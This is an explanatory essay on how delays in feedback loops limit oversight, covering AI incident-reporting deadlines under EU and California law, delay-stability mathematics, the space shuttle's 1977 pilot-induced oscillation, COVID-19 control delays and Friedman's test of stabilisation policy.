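| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 51 months |

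The EU figure is long partly because the subject changed while the law was being written. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during negotiations. Duties for high-risk systems, including the 15-day reports, were due to start a year after those for general-purpose models, in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of these high-risk duties to as late as December 2027.

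A reporting deadline shortens only one part of this loop, the regulator's recognition lag. It runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so it doesn't shorten the time before that. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a 72-hour rule would not have required a report until August. If the same rule had covered the Hugging Face breach, with the clock starting on 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the company disclosed the breach publicly. Under a 15-day rule, it would have been due on 4 August. A deadline could even discourage developers from looking hard for incidents, since it doesn't start until they find one. Shortening the developer's own recognition lag takes monitoring or audits.

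A shorter reporting deadline doesn't speed up what happens after the report. Suppose an incident shows that California needs a new law, and the legislature moves as fast as it did on SB 53, which took 359 days from introduction to effect. With a 15-day deadline, the new law would take effect 374 days after the developer discovered the incident. Cutting the deadline to 72 hours would reduce that to 362 days, or by about 3%.

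Reporting deadlines help a regulator more if it already has the power to act. If an agency can issue a warning or go to court within two weeks of a report, shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours cuts the time from discovery to action from 29 days to 17. Voluntary disclosure can be much slower. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so a regulator who relied on those alone could learn of an incident half a year after the company did.

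A law may take a long time to change anything even after it takes effect. The SEC adopted its market access rule, which required firms like Knight to control the risks of automated trading, in November 2010, and firms had to start complying in July 2011. Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but a year later the firm lost $460 million because it lacked controls that the rule required. The SEC brought its first case under the rule, against Knight, in October 2013, more than 14 months after the loss and nearly three years after adopting the rule. Measuring the loop's delay only up to the law's effective date would leave out this part.

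### The lags of one firm and one legislature

For California, the supervised variable is how many serious AI incidents go unreported to the state. Nobody knows when such incidents first went unreported, but a usable start date is February 2024, when Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed a later bill, SB 53, the following year. For the effect lag, the table uses the first annual summary of incident reports under SB 53, which the state's emergency office can send to the legislature from January 2027.

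| Lag | OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach | California and incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 8 days (11 to 19 July) | Unknown, ending by February 2024 |
| Decision | About 1 day | About 20 months, including the veto |
| Implementation | Began the same day | 3 months |
| Effect | None on the breach, already over | At least 12 months to the first summary |
| Largest known part | Recognition | Decision |
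| What would shorten it | Alerts that quickly reach someone who can stop the test | Letting an agency update the rules without a new law |

An alert within 30 minutes of the first intrusion on 11 July would have reached OpenAI's staff while the breach was still going on. They would then have needed to stop the test, which the on-call staff had declined to do two weeks earlier.

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California's decision lag would have been less than eight months instead of 20. He vetoed it because he thought it was a bad bill, then asked a group of experts for advice, which fed into SB 53. At least some of the extra year went into working out what the correction should be. An agency with the power to update reporting rules could respond faster to the next problem, though it would also need time to think.

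## Working out how much delay a correction can bear

Once an overseer knows the total delay, the next decision is how strongly to correct. In the earlier worked example, with readings one step old, the error died away without overshoot up to a strength of 1/4 and stopped dying away at a strength of 1. Loops that correct continuously have similar limits, which follow from one short equation:

rate of change of x at time t = −K × x(t − L)

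Here x is the error in the supervised variable, L is the total delay and K is the strength of correction, now expressed per unit of time. An overseer with K = 0.2 per week and no delay reduces the error at a rate of 20% of its current size per week, halving it about every three and a half weeks. With a four-week delay, the same overseer corrects for the error as it was four weeks earlier.

Stability depends only on the product KL. Measuring time in days instead of weeks divides K by seven and multiplies L by seven, leaving KL unchanged, so the same limits on KL apply to a trader with a delay of seconds and a regulator with a delay of months. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, describes three cases. When KL is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the error dies away without overshoot. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), it oscillates but settles.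 Above π/2, the swings grow without limit. Haskovec notes that many more-complicated models in biology and physics reduce to this equation near their resting point, and the same limit appears in a model of regulated agents.

### Where the two limits come from

Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, derived both limits with elementary mathematics, after asking around for a textbook derivation and not finding one. The method starts by guessing that the error has the form e^(λt), which shrinks steadily if λ is a negative number. Putting this into the equation and cancelling the common factor gives

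λ = −K × e^(−λL)

Multiplying both sides by L and writing z for λL turns this into

z × e^z = −KL

The quantity e^z is the factor by which the error changes over one delay. If z is real, the error never crosses the target. The lowest value z × e^z can take for real z is −1/e, at z = −1, where its slope, (1 + z) × e^z, is zero. So when KL is greater than 1/e, no real z satisfies the equation, and the error has to oscillate.

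As in the stepwise example, the error settles fastest at exactly this limit, eventually shrinking by a factor of about 2.7 in each delay.

At the upper limit, x swings without growing or dying away, as in x = cos(ωt), where ω is the frequency in radians per unit of time (a full cycle is 2π radians). Its rate of change, −ω sin(ωt), must equal the overseer's correction, −K cos(ωt − ωL), at every moment. The delay must therefore shift the cosine by a quarter of a cycle to turn it into a sine, so ωL = π/2. The sizes must also match, so K = ω. Substituting K for ω gives the limit, KL = π/2.

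At the limit, the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so the period is four times the delay. Ohira and Ohira (2022) also find this in *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations*. When the error peaks, the overseer is acting on a reading from a quarter of a cycle earlier, when the error was zero, and so does nothing. When the error passes through zero, the overseer is acting on the peak reading and corrects at full strength, which drives the variable just as far to the other side.

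The stepwise example fits this pattern well. Its overseer used a reading one step old and took another step to make the correction, so the average delay was about one and a half steps. Four times that is six steps, which is exactly the length of its endless cycle. Multiplying the stepwise limits of 1/4 and 1 by this delay gives KL values of 0.375 and 1.5, close to 0.37 and 1.57.

### The limits in weeks

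An overseer who corrects at a rate of 0.2 per week can bear a delay of 1.57 ÷ 0.2 = 7.9 weeks before the swings stop dying away, but only 0.37 ÷ 0.2 = 1.8 weeks before corrections start to overshoot. Doubling the rate to 0.4 per week halves both limits, to 3.9 and 0.9 weeks.

The table shows what happens in between. It assumes that the error appears suddenly and that nothing else disturbs the variable.

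| Delay at K = 0.2 per week | KL | First overshoot, as a share of the original error | Each later swing, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.2 | None | No swings |
| 1.8 weeks | 0.37 | None | No swings |
| 2.5 weeks | 0.5 | 4% | 4% |
| 4 weeks | 0.8 | 30% | 29% |
| 6 weeks | 1.2 | 70% | 66% |
| 7.9 weeks | 1.57 | 107% | 100% |
| 10 weeks | 2 | 150% | 138% |

The lower limit is stricter than most overseers need. At a delay of 2.5 weeks, more than a third above that limit, the overshoot is only 4% of the original error, which few people would notice in real data. The upper limit is too high to use as a target. At six weeks the loop is mathematically stable, but the first overshoot is 70% of the original error and the swings take most of a year to fade.

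For the bank's fraud team, whose total delay is three days, the limits are 0.12 and 0.52 per day. If the team corrects at 0.2 per day, it overshoots by about 12% and then settles. But if a holiday stretches the delay to nine days, the upper limit falls to 0.17 per day, and correcting at 0.2 produces growing swings. The team should therefore set its correction rate for the longest delay it expects, or correct more gently whenever it knows its information is unusually old.

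The spread of the readings' ages matters as well as their average. If an overseer acts on a running average of past readings, with weights that fall off exponentially with age, overshoot begins when K times the average age exceeds 1/4, according to Haskovec, compared with 0.37 for a fixed delay. But if the loop has no other delay, it never becomes unstable, however strong the correction, because the average always includes some fresh readings. A fixed delay that hides everything from the last four weeks is therefore more dangerous than an average that reaches back just as far.

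### The Nyquist criterion

Few real loops are as simple as this equation. The variable may have momentum, or the overseer may react differently to fast and slow changes. Harry Nyquist of Bell Laboratories published a more general test in 1932, two years after Felix Strecker of Siemens found it independently. It works for any loop whose effects are proportional to their causes and whose behaviour doesn't change over time.

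If the loop were cut where the overseer reads the variable, someone could feed the overseer invented readings that rise and fall in a steady wave, and record how much the overseer's corrections take away from the variable. The amount taken away would rise and fall with the same period, but it would lag behind the readings, and its swings might be larger or smaller than those in the readings.

Corrections cancel the error when the returning wave is in step with the readings, but reinforce it when the wave is half a cycle late, because the overseer then subtracts when the variable is already low and adds when it is already high. A wave that returns half a cycle late and at exactly its original size will sustain itself once someone reconnects the loop.

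The test uses a plot with one point for each frequency. A point's distance from the centre is the size of the returning wave relative to the original, and its direction shows the lag. The point is directly right of the centre if the returning wave is in step with the original, directly below if it is a quarter of a cycle late, and directly left if it is half a cycle late. The *critical point* is directly left of the centre, at a distance of 1.

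When there is no delay and the overseer follows the simple equation, the plot is a straight line that rises from far below the page to the centre. Every wave still returns a quarter of a cycle late, because the corrections take time to build up, and slow waves return much larger than fast ones. The line never comes near the critical point.

Delay rotates each point clockwise around the centre without changing its distance. A four-week delay is a small part of a two-year wave but more than half of a seven-week one, so the points for fast waves turn much further. The straight line bends into a spiral, which crosses the left side of the drawing on its way to the centre. With K = 0.2 and a four-week delay, it first crosses at a distance of 0.51, safely inside the critical point. With a ten-week delay, it first crosses at 1.27, so the curve goes around the critical point.

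According to the Nyquist criterion, a closed loop is unstable once the curve encircles the critical point. If errors grow by themselves, the curve must instead encircle the point a certain number of times for the loop to be stable. In the simple loop, the spiral crosses the negative real axis at a distance of 2KL/π from the origin, which reaches 1 when KL = π/2.

The drawing also shows how much room a stable loop has left. The *crossover frequency* is the frequency at which the returning wave is the same size as the original. The *phase margin* is the further lag, as an angle, that would make this wave half a cycle late. Dividing that angle by the crossover frequency turns it into time:

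delay margin = phase margin ÷ crossover frequency

A phase margin of 60 degrees is 1.05 radians. At a crossover frequency of 0.2 radians per week, the delay margin is 1.05 ÷ 0.2 = 5.2 weeks. This is on top of any delay the loop already has. The overseer with K = 0.2 per week has this margin when the existing delay is 2.6 weeks, and the two add up, before rounding, to the 7.9 weeks found earlier.

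The same phase margin allows less delay in a faster loop. At 2 radians per week, a margin of 60 degrees allows only about half a week. Designers of electronic amplifiers usually want a margin of at least 45 degrees and often aim for 60. An overseer who adopts this rule still has to convert the angle into days or weeks and compare the result with the delays that might occur.

Engineers also use a *gain margin*, the factor by which the strength of correction could rise before the loop reaches its stability limit. The National Research Council puts this margin at about 1.5 for a pilot in a demanding tracking task, so a pilot who reacts 50% more strongly, or an aircraft that becomes 50% more sensitive, would use up the margin.

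Each margin applies only when nothing else changes. In a simulated example from *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025), a control loop stayed stable with a delay in the actuator, the part that carries out the commands. It also stayed stable with a sensor that exaggerates certain vibrations, but the two changes together made it unstable. Human oversight could likewise become unstable sooner than either margin indicates if staff become both slower and jumpier in the same crisis.

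### The price of a gentle correction

The limit applies to K times L, so an overseer can stay within it at any delay by correcting more weakly. But weaker corrections let errors last longer. If something pushes the variable up by one unit a week, the error grows until the correction balances the push, which happens at 5 units when K = 0.2 per week and at 20 units when K = 0.05 per week.

An overseer who wants no overshoot has to keep K at or below 0.37 ÷ L, so the lasting error is at least 2.7 times the drift during one delay. At the bank, the share of wrongly blocked payments drifts by about 0.004 percentage points in three days, so a gentle correction leaves an error of about 0.012 points, well within the bank's margin of 0.1. Such an overseer cannot keep a variable within its safe range if it drifts by the whole of that range in one delay. Responding to how long an error has lasted, as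 well as to its size, can remove the lasting error, but this also adds lag.

Errors that come and go are even harder to correct. Suppose an outside influence makes the variable rise and fall regularly, and the overseer has a four-week delay. This table gives the size of the remaining swing relative to its size without intervention.

| Length of the outside cycle | K = 0.2 per week | K = 0.05 per week |
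|---|---|---|
| Two years | 31% | 88% |
| One year | 67% | 113% |
| 21 weeks | 222% | 118% |
| 4 weeks | 99% | 100% |

The stronger overseer removes more than two-thirds of a two-year swing but more than doubles a 21-week one. This loop is stable, with a phase margin of about 44 degrees, so a test for stability alone would not reveal the problem. At 21 weeks the outside influence matches the timing of the loop's own swings, and each late correction adds to the next push. The weaker overseer does much less harm at 21 weeks but barely reduces even the two-year swing. Neither has much effect on a four-week cycle, which is over before the first correction arrives.

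An overseer needs to know how long disturbances usually last before choosing how strongly to correct them. If most last for years, the stronger correction is better. If many come and go within a few months, it is better to shorten the delay, or to ignore those disturbances and respond only to the slower trend.

### The space shuttle's fifth glide

In 1977 NASA tested the space shuttle's landing by releasing the *Enterprise*, a shuttle built only for gliding, from the top of a Boeing 747. The first four flights landed without trouble on a dry lakebed. On the fifth, on 26 October, the astronaut Fred Haise tried to land precisely on a concrete runway. The *Enterprise* touched down hard, bounced, pitched down and rolled to the right (NASA, 2023).

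*Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation* (Smith, 1981) examines the flight recordings, which show Haise moving the controller back and forth through more than 20 degrees about once every two seconds. The oscillation began in pitch and spread to roll, because the same control surfaces govern both and the computers gave pitch priority. It lasted more than 12 seconds in all. Engineers call this a *pilot-induced oscillation*, although the aircraft contributes at least as much as the pilot.

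NASA puts the delay between moving the stick and moving the control surface at 200 to 300 milliseconds, the time the system took to convert signals, run its calculations and move the hydraulics. Smith cites an estimate of up to 380 milliseconds. A two-second swing would imply a delay of about 500 milliseconds if the simple equation applied, but that figure should exceed the system's delay because the loop also includes the aircraft's own response and the pilot's reaction time. Smith's fuller model, with a 400-millisecond delay, was most prone to oscillate at about 3 radians per second, or one swing every 2.1 seconds, which is very close to what happened.

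Smith used the Nyquist condition to calculate the *critical pilot gain*, the strength of pilot reaction at which an oscillation would sustain itself. Adding 100 milliseconds of delay at least halved this gain. Two features of the shuttle worsened the problem. The controller gave a stronger response per degree the further the pilot moved it. The control surfaces could also turn no faster than 20 degrees a second, so they fell further behind when large commands required more speed.

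A speed limit of this kind can greatly lengthen a delay. The National Research Council describes how a JAS 39, a Swedish fighter, rolled sharply at the Stockholm Water Festival and its control surfaces reached their speed limit. This raised the effective delay in pitch from under 100 milliseconds to around 800. In the simple equation, that would cut the strongest correction the loop can bear by a factor of eight. The pilot ejected 5.9 seconds into the incident, and nobody was hurt.

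Haise's oscillation ended only when the *Enterprise* had lost so much energy that it had to land. A light-aircraft incident shows the effect of lowering the pilot's gain in mid-flight more clearly, though the delay wasn't measured. The pilot, who described the incident in Kitplanes' *Wind Tunnel*, was holding the aircraft about a foot above the runway when a gust pushed it off the centreline. The pilot overcorrected one way and then the other for two or three cycles before recognising what was happening. The oscillation stopped when the pilot froze the stick in the centre.

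NASA then used an F-8 jet to find out how much delay a shuttle pilot could tolerate. Four pilots flew fast approaches with various delays added to the controls, including 57 approaches between 7 and 17 April 1978. One pilot, Tom McMurtry, was surprised by how well he could adapt. But on 18 April, with 100 milliseconds added to the jet's normal response, John Manke pulled the nose up a little too high after touching the runway, pushed it down too hard and almost hit the ground nose first. It took him more than five swings to recover. He solved the problem by switching off the added delay and then turning the jet's automatic stabilisation, which had disconnected itself, back on, rather than by flying more gently.

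The pilots in these flights used both remedies in the equation: the light-aircraft pilot reduced K to zero, and Manke reduced L. The shuttle's engineers could not easily shorten its delay, so they reduced the strength of correction, but only where it did harm. *Space Shuttle Pilot-Induced-Oscillation Research Testing* (Powers, 1984) describes a filter that made the stick less sensitive as the pilot's movements approached the frequency of the oscillation. Slow movements kept their full effect, which avoided part of the drawbacks of weak correction. A company could similarly respond fully to a lasting rise in errors, but only partly to changes that reverse about as often as its own correction loop tends to oscillate.

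NASA also had pilots choose the moment of touchdown by speed instead of aiming for a fixed spot on the runway, so they no longer needed to make such quick and precise corrections.

Ordinary testing had not prepared the shuttle programme for this oscillation. Smith notes that an earlier analysis had predicted it and that some simulator studies had shown a tendency towards it, but according to NASA thousands of hours of shuttle simulation had failed to reveal it. After the flight, Powers found that pilots landing in a ground simulator with good motion and visuals still noticed very little of the problem, while those in an aircraft modified to fly like the shuttle noticed it often. Even in the modified aircraft, pilots who had got used to it could make a normal landing with little sign of trouble. To expose the problem, the testers made them sidestep 45 metres at a height of 30 metres and then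 added a simulated gust. An oversight team would need a similarly stressful drill to find its real gain margin.

### Signs that the limit is near

A loop close to its limit recovers slowly from small disturbances, which scientists who study ecosystems and the climate call *critical slowing down*. In a study published in December 2025, van Beers, an aerospace engineer at Delft University of Technology, and colleagues tested whether this slow recovery could warn of trouble in a drone. Their results come from 247 one-minute flights in which a small four-propeller drone hovered, circled or flew around the corners of an invisible box, sometimes in the wind of a large fan.

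The researchers trimmed one propeller at a time by 10% or 15% and compared these flights with 50 flights with all propellers intact. They varied damage, not delay, but both can make a feedback loop less stable. The drone consistently lost control at about 30% damage, and sometimes at 15% in demanding conditions.

Their warning signal was *lag-1 autocorrelation*, the correlation between each reading and the next. When a system recovers slowly, consecutive readings tend to be alike, so the correlation rises. The researchers calculated it from each rotor's speed over 0.6-second windows. A randomly chosen value from the damaged drone was higher than one from the undamaged drone 59% of the time at 10% damage and 76% of the time at 15%, where 50% would mean no difference. At 10% damage, the typical increase was about a quarter of the spread of the middle half of the undamaged values. At 15%, it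 was slightly more than that whole spread.

The signal rose at 10% damage even though the drone still followed its path closely, so it picked up a weakness that did not show in the drone's performance. But 59% is only a little better than chance when comparing a single pair of values, so an overseer would need many readings to rely on the signal. The 247 flights show the signal rising as the drone became easier to upset, but because none ended in a crash, they do not show how the signal changes in the last seconds before a drone loses control.

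Van Beers and colleagues caution that the signal doesn't show how far away the limit is or what is causing the trouble. It also has to be compared with a baseline from a healthy system. If the system was already close to its limit when the baseline was measured, it could become unstable before the signal changed noticeably.

In a slowly sampled loop, the correlation between consecutive readings can even move the wrong way. If random shocks hit the stepwise loop with readings one step old, the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.53 as the loop's strength rises from 0.25 to 0.9, close to the limit of 1. Near the limit, a full swing takes only about six readings, so each reading differs a lot from the next. The drone's sensors took hundreds of readings a second, but an institution with monthly or quarterly figures could easily have this few readings per swing.

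Such an institution can time the swings. If each lasts roughly four to five times the total delay, the institution's own corrections may be causing them. The first overshoot after a single clear disturbance also gives a rough idea of how close the loop is to its limit, provided the loop behaves like the simple equation and nothing else happens at the same time. An overshoot of 30% means the loop is at about half of its limit, and one of 70% means it is at about three-quarters.

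## Problems that grow while the overseer decides

In the loops described so far, an error stays the same until the overseer or some outside influence changes it. Other errors multiply on their own. People with a virus infect others, and programmers copy a faulty line of code from programs that already contain it. By the time a late correction takes effect, the problem is bigger than it was when the overseer saw it.

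The stepwise example from the first section needs only one change to show this. The error now grows by a factor g at each step, while the overseer's reading is still one step old:

next error = g × present error − k × previous error

With g = 1.5, the overseer can bring the error down with any k between 0.5 and 1. The lower limit is g − 1, because a weaker correction can't keep up with the growth. The upper limit stays at 1, so faster growth narrows the range. At g = 2, where the uncorrected error doubles at every step, the two limits meet and no strength works. Starting from 10, a strength of 1 then gives 10, 20, 30, 40, 50. A strength of 1.5 gives 10, 20, 25, 20, 2.5, −25, −53.8. The stronger correction reverses the growth, but then pushes the error past the target and into ever larger swings.

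### Where the workable range closes

The continuous version adds a growth term to the equation in the previous section:

rate of change of x at time t = a × x(t) − K × x(t − L)

Here a is the growth rate, ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the doubling time. A problem that doubles every three months has a growth rate of 0.23 per month.

The lower limit is K = a, where growth and correction exactly cancel for an error that is holding still. At the upper limit the error again swings steadily, as in x = cos(ωt), so growth and correction together must equal −ω sin(ωt) at every moment. Splitting the delayed cosine into its cosine and sine parts and matching each of them gives

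K cos(ωL) = a and K sin(ωL) = ω

and dividing one by the other gives

aL = ωL ÷ tan(ωL)

An angle between zero and a quarter of a turn is smaller than its tangent, so the right-hand side is below 1. A workable range therefore exists only if aL is below 1. As aL approaches 1, the angle shrinks to zero and the upper limit falls to the lower one, K = a.

The total delay must be shorter than 1 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44, doubling times. The stepwise overseer lost control at nearly the same ratio, with an average delay of about one and a half steps and an error that doubled once per step.

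This is how the range closes for a problem that doubles every three months:

| Total delay | Workable strengths, per month | Time to halve an error at the best strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.23 to 1.43 | 0.9 months |
| 2 months | 0.23 to 0.65 | 2.6 months |
| 3 months | 0.23 to 0.39 | 6.8 months |
| 4 months | 0.23 to 0.26 | 37 months |
| Over 4.3 months | None | Never |

As delay grows, control becomes too slow to be useful well before it becomes impossible. If a problem doubles every 3 months and corrections are delayed by four months, even an overseer who corrected with exactly the right strength would need about three years to halve an error. If the doubling time then fell to 2.7 months, no strength would work. With a 3-month doubling time and a 12-month delay, the problem doubles four times before the first correction takes effect, so it is then 16 times as large as when it was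 measured.

Engineers therefore stay far inside the limit. *Feedback Fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides (Åström, 2020), recommends keeping aL below 0.33, which means a delay of less than about half the doubling time. When someone balances a stick upright, for example, a short stick falls faster than a long one, so it tolerates less delay. By this rule, a person with a nerve delay of 0.07 seconds can balance a stick only if it is longer than about half a metre, while a camera system with a delay of 0.02 seconds can balance one as short as about 4 centimetres.

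The X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings, ran into a similar limit. At some speeds, an uncorrected pitching error doubled roughly every 0.12 seconds. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) recounts how several teams worked on its controls with advanced design software and discovered only at the last moment that the aircraft was almost too unstable for its hardware. The flexing airframe and the computers' sampling rate limited how quickly the controls could reliably act. The military standard required a phase margin of 45 degrees, but Stein calculated that his idealised design could reach only about 35. The X-29 flew because the authorities relaxed the standard for it. Stein's calculation used only the growth rate, the speed of the hardware and the desired performance, so the teams could have done it before designing anything.

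### Estimating the present from an old reading

An overseer with an old reading can try to estimate the variable's current value. The late overseer in the first section subtracted 10 twice because the second reading did not yet show the first correction. In 1957 the engineer Otto Smith proposed a controller, the *Smith predictor*, that accounts for corrections the readings do not yet show. It bases its corrections on a model of the system without the delay. When a real reading arrives, the controller compares it with the model's prediction for the time the reading was taken and adjusts for the difference. With a perfect model, the delay no longer limits how strongly the controller can correct.

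The original design fails when errors grow on their own, because any small gap between the model and the real system grows too. Later designs restart from each new reading and project forward over only one delay. Suppose a fault doubles every three months, and the latest count, now six months old, found 100 faulty programs. Left alone, they would have become 400. But three months ago the company repaired 100 programs, and those would have become 200 by now, so the estimate for today is 200. The overseer can act on that estimate as if it were a current count, even though a six-month delay is too long for any correction based on the old count alone.

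The estimate also magnifies mistakes. If the true count six months ago was 110, there are now 240 faulty programs, so a miscount of 10 has become an error of 40. If the fault actually doubles every two and a half months, there are now about 298, roughly 50% more than the overseer thinks.

*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) proves that an unstable loop with a delay must magnify some errors in its readings by at least e^(aL), the factor by which the problem grows during one delay, whatever the controller. Åström gives the same bound. The factor is 4 for a delay of two doubling times and 16 for a delay of four. To hold back an error growing at its natural rate, the loop has to respond to the error's full present size. The delayed reading is too small by a factor of e^(aL), so the rest of the loop must amplify it by that factor. A standard theorem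 then implies that the loop magnifies some steady wave of measurement error by at least as much. The proof covers the same kinds of loop as the Nyquist criterion.

Leong and Doyle assume that a person balancing a stick by eye has a delay of about 0.3 seconds. Their formula gives a minimum magnification of 2.6 for a stick 1.5 metres long and 6.7 for one a quarter as long, which falls faster. If a cap hides the upper part of the longer stick and the person watches a point half a metre up, the minimum rises to about 16. Watching the wrong thing can therefore be worse for an overseer than facing a faster problem.

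Prediction also requires knowing the delay. In *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, Middleton and Miller (2007) considered a controller that must work for every delay from zero up to some maximum. If the controller follows a fixed linear rule and the system has an error that grows steadily at rate a, the maximum cannot exceed 2 ÷ a, or about 2.9 doubling times, which is twice the limit for a simple proportional correction. In their worked example, the controllers that came close to the best possible maximum had very poor gain margins, so a slightly wrong strength of correction would have made the system unstable. Rules that change over time can exceed the limit in theory, but they offer little help to an institution whose delay varies unpredictably and whose data are poor.

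### COVID-19 in the spring of 2020

Governments faced this problem during the COVID-19 epidemic, when infections doubled within days but test results took more than a week to reflect new infections. *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?* (Casella, 2020) fits a simple model to four outbreaks. The doubling times below are for the period after growth first slowed but before the effects of lockdown appeared.

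| Country | Doubling time | Reporting delay | Delay in doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.3 days | 12 days | 2.8 |
| Italy | 5.2 days | 9 days | 1.7 |
| France | 5.3 days | 12 days | 2.3 |
| United Kingdom | 5.8 days | 10 days | 1.7 |

Every delay exceeds 1.44 doubling times, even without the two to four days that Casella allows for making and carrying out a decision. When cases were doubling every two and a half to three and a half days at the start of the outbreaks, the ratios ranged from about 3 to nearly 5.

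Under *mitigation*, one of two strategies Casella compared, a government lets the epidemic continue along a planned path that hospitals can handle, and adjusts restrictions as reports come in. Britain followed this strategy until 16 March 2020 and Sweden until at least 10 June. Nobody knew how well the restrictions worked (one estimate Casella cites put the reduction in transmission from a lockdown anywhere between 10% and 80%), so he asked for a safety margin. With that margin, the total delay has to stay below about a quarter of a doubling time. A delay of 12 days is therefore acceptable only if the epidemic doubles no faster than about once every 53 days, which means each infected person infects fewer than 1.1 others. Halving the delay would raise that limit only to 1.2.

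Under *suppression*, a government waits for active cases to reach a threshold and then imposes restrictions strong enough to shrink the epidemic. The response doesn't need fine tuning, so it can work despite a long delay, but the threshold has to be low. Reported infections keep growing until the reports reflect the restrictions, and active cases grow for longer still because people take weeks to recover. Casella calculated that active cases peaked at 8 times their number when the government acted in Italy, and at 10 times in France. About 4% of active cases in Italy needed intensive care. A region with 1,000 intensive-care beds could therefore cope with 25,000 active cases, but would have to lock down at about 3,100, while most of those beds were still empty.

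Later events supported the warning about acting early. On 21 September 2020 the British government's scientific advisers listed a short lockdown among the measures to consider at once, but England's second lockdown did not begin until 5 November. The Office for National Statistics, which tested a random sample of households, estimated that the share of people infected in England rose from about one in 500 in mid-September to about one in 100 by late October. Britain had much better information than in March, and most of this delay was time taken to decide.

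The evidence on mitigation is less favourable to Casella. Deaths in Sweden peaked in April 2020 and fell through the summer without a lockdown, although Sweden lost several times as many people per head as its Nordic neighbours. People had begun to protect themselves. In the United States, the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that visits to businesses fell by 60% that spring, and that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. Sweden doesn't disprove Casella's limit, which concerns fast-growing epidemics, because voluntary caution helped to slow the spread. But a government may overestimate the danger if it assumes that nothing except its own slow response will curb an epidemic.

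### Corrections that change the growth rate

Casella's limit on mitigation also depends on treating the planned path of the epidemic as nearly constant while the government responds. This simplification is questionable, because cases that double every five days grow more than fivefold in 12 days. He acknowledges that no theorem rules out a better policy than the kind he analysed.

Restrictions lower the rate at which cases grow, whereas K in the equation above subtracts a quantity from the problem. A government could instead set its restrictions according to how many doublings the epidemic is above plan. Without intervention, that number rises at a steady pace, regardless of its size. The simple equation of the previous section then applies, and the loop is stable if KL is below 1.57 and the restrictions can be made strong enough to halt the epidemic, however fast it grows.

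So the limit of 1.44 doubling times applies only to corrections that remove part of the problem in proportion to an old reading, such as repairing faulty programs or closing fraudulent accounts. Preventing programmers from copying the faulty line changes the growth rate instead, and can work after a longer delay.

But a stable loop can still settle at a terrible level. With a delay of 12 days, the strongest correction that avoids overshoot is about 0.031 per day. At that strength, if cases unexpectedly start doubling every five days, they reach about 90 times the planned number before the restrictions balance the growth. The government can do better by correcting more strongly and accepting some overshoot, or by estimating in advance how much restriction it will need, but neither undoes the growth that occurs before the first response.

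### How early a complete stop has to begin

A complete stop also escapes the limit, because it ends the growth outright. The overseer then has to decide when to order it:

trigger level = highest tolerable level ÷ 2^(total delay ÷ doubling time)

At a delay of four doubling times, the overseer has to act when the problem is at a sixteenth of the tolerable level, assuming the stop works instantly once it arrives. For Italy's reporting delay, the formula gives 3.3-fold growth, but active cases grew eightfold because the lockdown did not end all infections and patients stayed ill for weeks. Lifting a stop lets the growth resume unless someone has removed the cause.

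Many overseers don't have the power to stop a problem outright. Stein points out that a controller of limited strength can stabilise an unstable system only if the system starts close enough to the target. Suppose a company can repair at most 10 programs a month, while the number of faulty programs doubles every three months. Above about 43 faulty programs, the fault spreads faster than the company can repair it. If repairs start a year after the faulty programs are counted, they can succeed only if the count was below 3. An overseer who waits for clear evidence of a serious problem could easily start repairs too late.

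Growth eventually slows by itself as a virus runs out of people to infect or a fault runs out of programs to affect. A late overseer can rely on this slowdown only if the maximum spread is tolerable. If a fault could reach 10,000 programs and the company can tolerate 200, the fault's growth rate is still 98% of its original value when it passes 200. Casella left this slowdown out of his model because even the worst outbreaks in Western Europe were estimated to have infected less than 10% of the population after a few months.

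How much delay AI regulation can tolerate depends largely on what is doubling. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of AI research ability, the compute multiplier recently doubled every three months, while the final scores doubled every 14.6 months. Legislatures often need a year or more to act. But regulators try to reduce harms such as fraud losses or security breaches, which may grow faster or slower than a capability score, or not grow at all, so these figures don't show that regulation must fail. A proportional correction could be delayed by up to 4.3 months if the harm doubled every three months, and by up to 21 months if it doubled every 14.6. A regulator who could stop the harm completely, but needed a year to do it, would have to start when the harm was at about 6% of the tolerable level in the first case and about 57% in the second.

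## Checking whether lagged policy calms or amplifies fluctuations

An overseer who has been correcting a system for years can ask whether it would have been steadier without the corrections. Economists have argued about this since the mid-twentieth century, when many governments began trying to keep employment high by spending more in slumps and less in booms. Milton Friedman expressed the question in a few lines of algebra in *The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability* (1953). Forder and Monnery (2019), in *Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?*, consider the essay his most important contribution on stabilisation policy, although economists have taken relatively little notice of it since he won the prize in 1976.

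### Friedman's test

Friedman split the movements of national income into two parts. X is how far income would have strayed from its normal level without the policy, and Y is what the policy adds or takes away. People observe only the sum, X + Y, and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is

variance of (X + Y) = σX² + σY² + 2ρσXσY

Here σX and σY are the standard deviations of the two parts, and ρ is the correlation between them. The policy reduces the variance only if the last two terms add up to less than zero, which means

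ρ < −σY ÷ (2σX)

A policy as large as the disturbance therefore reduces the variance only if its correlation with the disturbance is below −0.5. If X and Y follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.5 means that the policy pushes in the right direction two-thirds of the time. A policy of this size that is right 60% of the time raises the variance by 38%. A policy unrelated to the disturbance adds variance whatever its size. Even a perfectly timed policy adds variance if it is more than twice as large as the disturbance.

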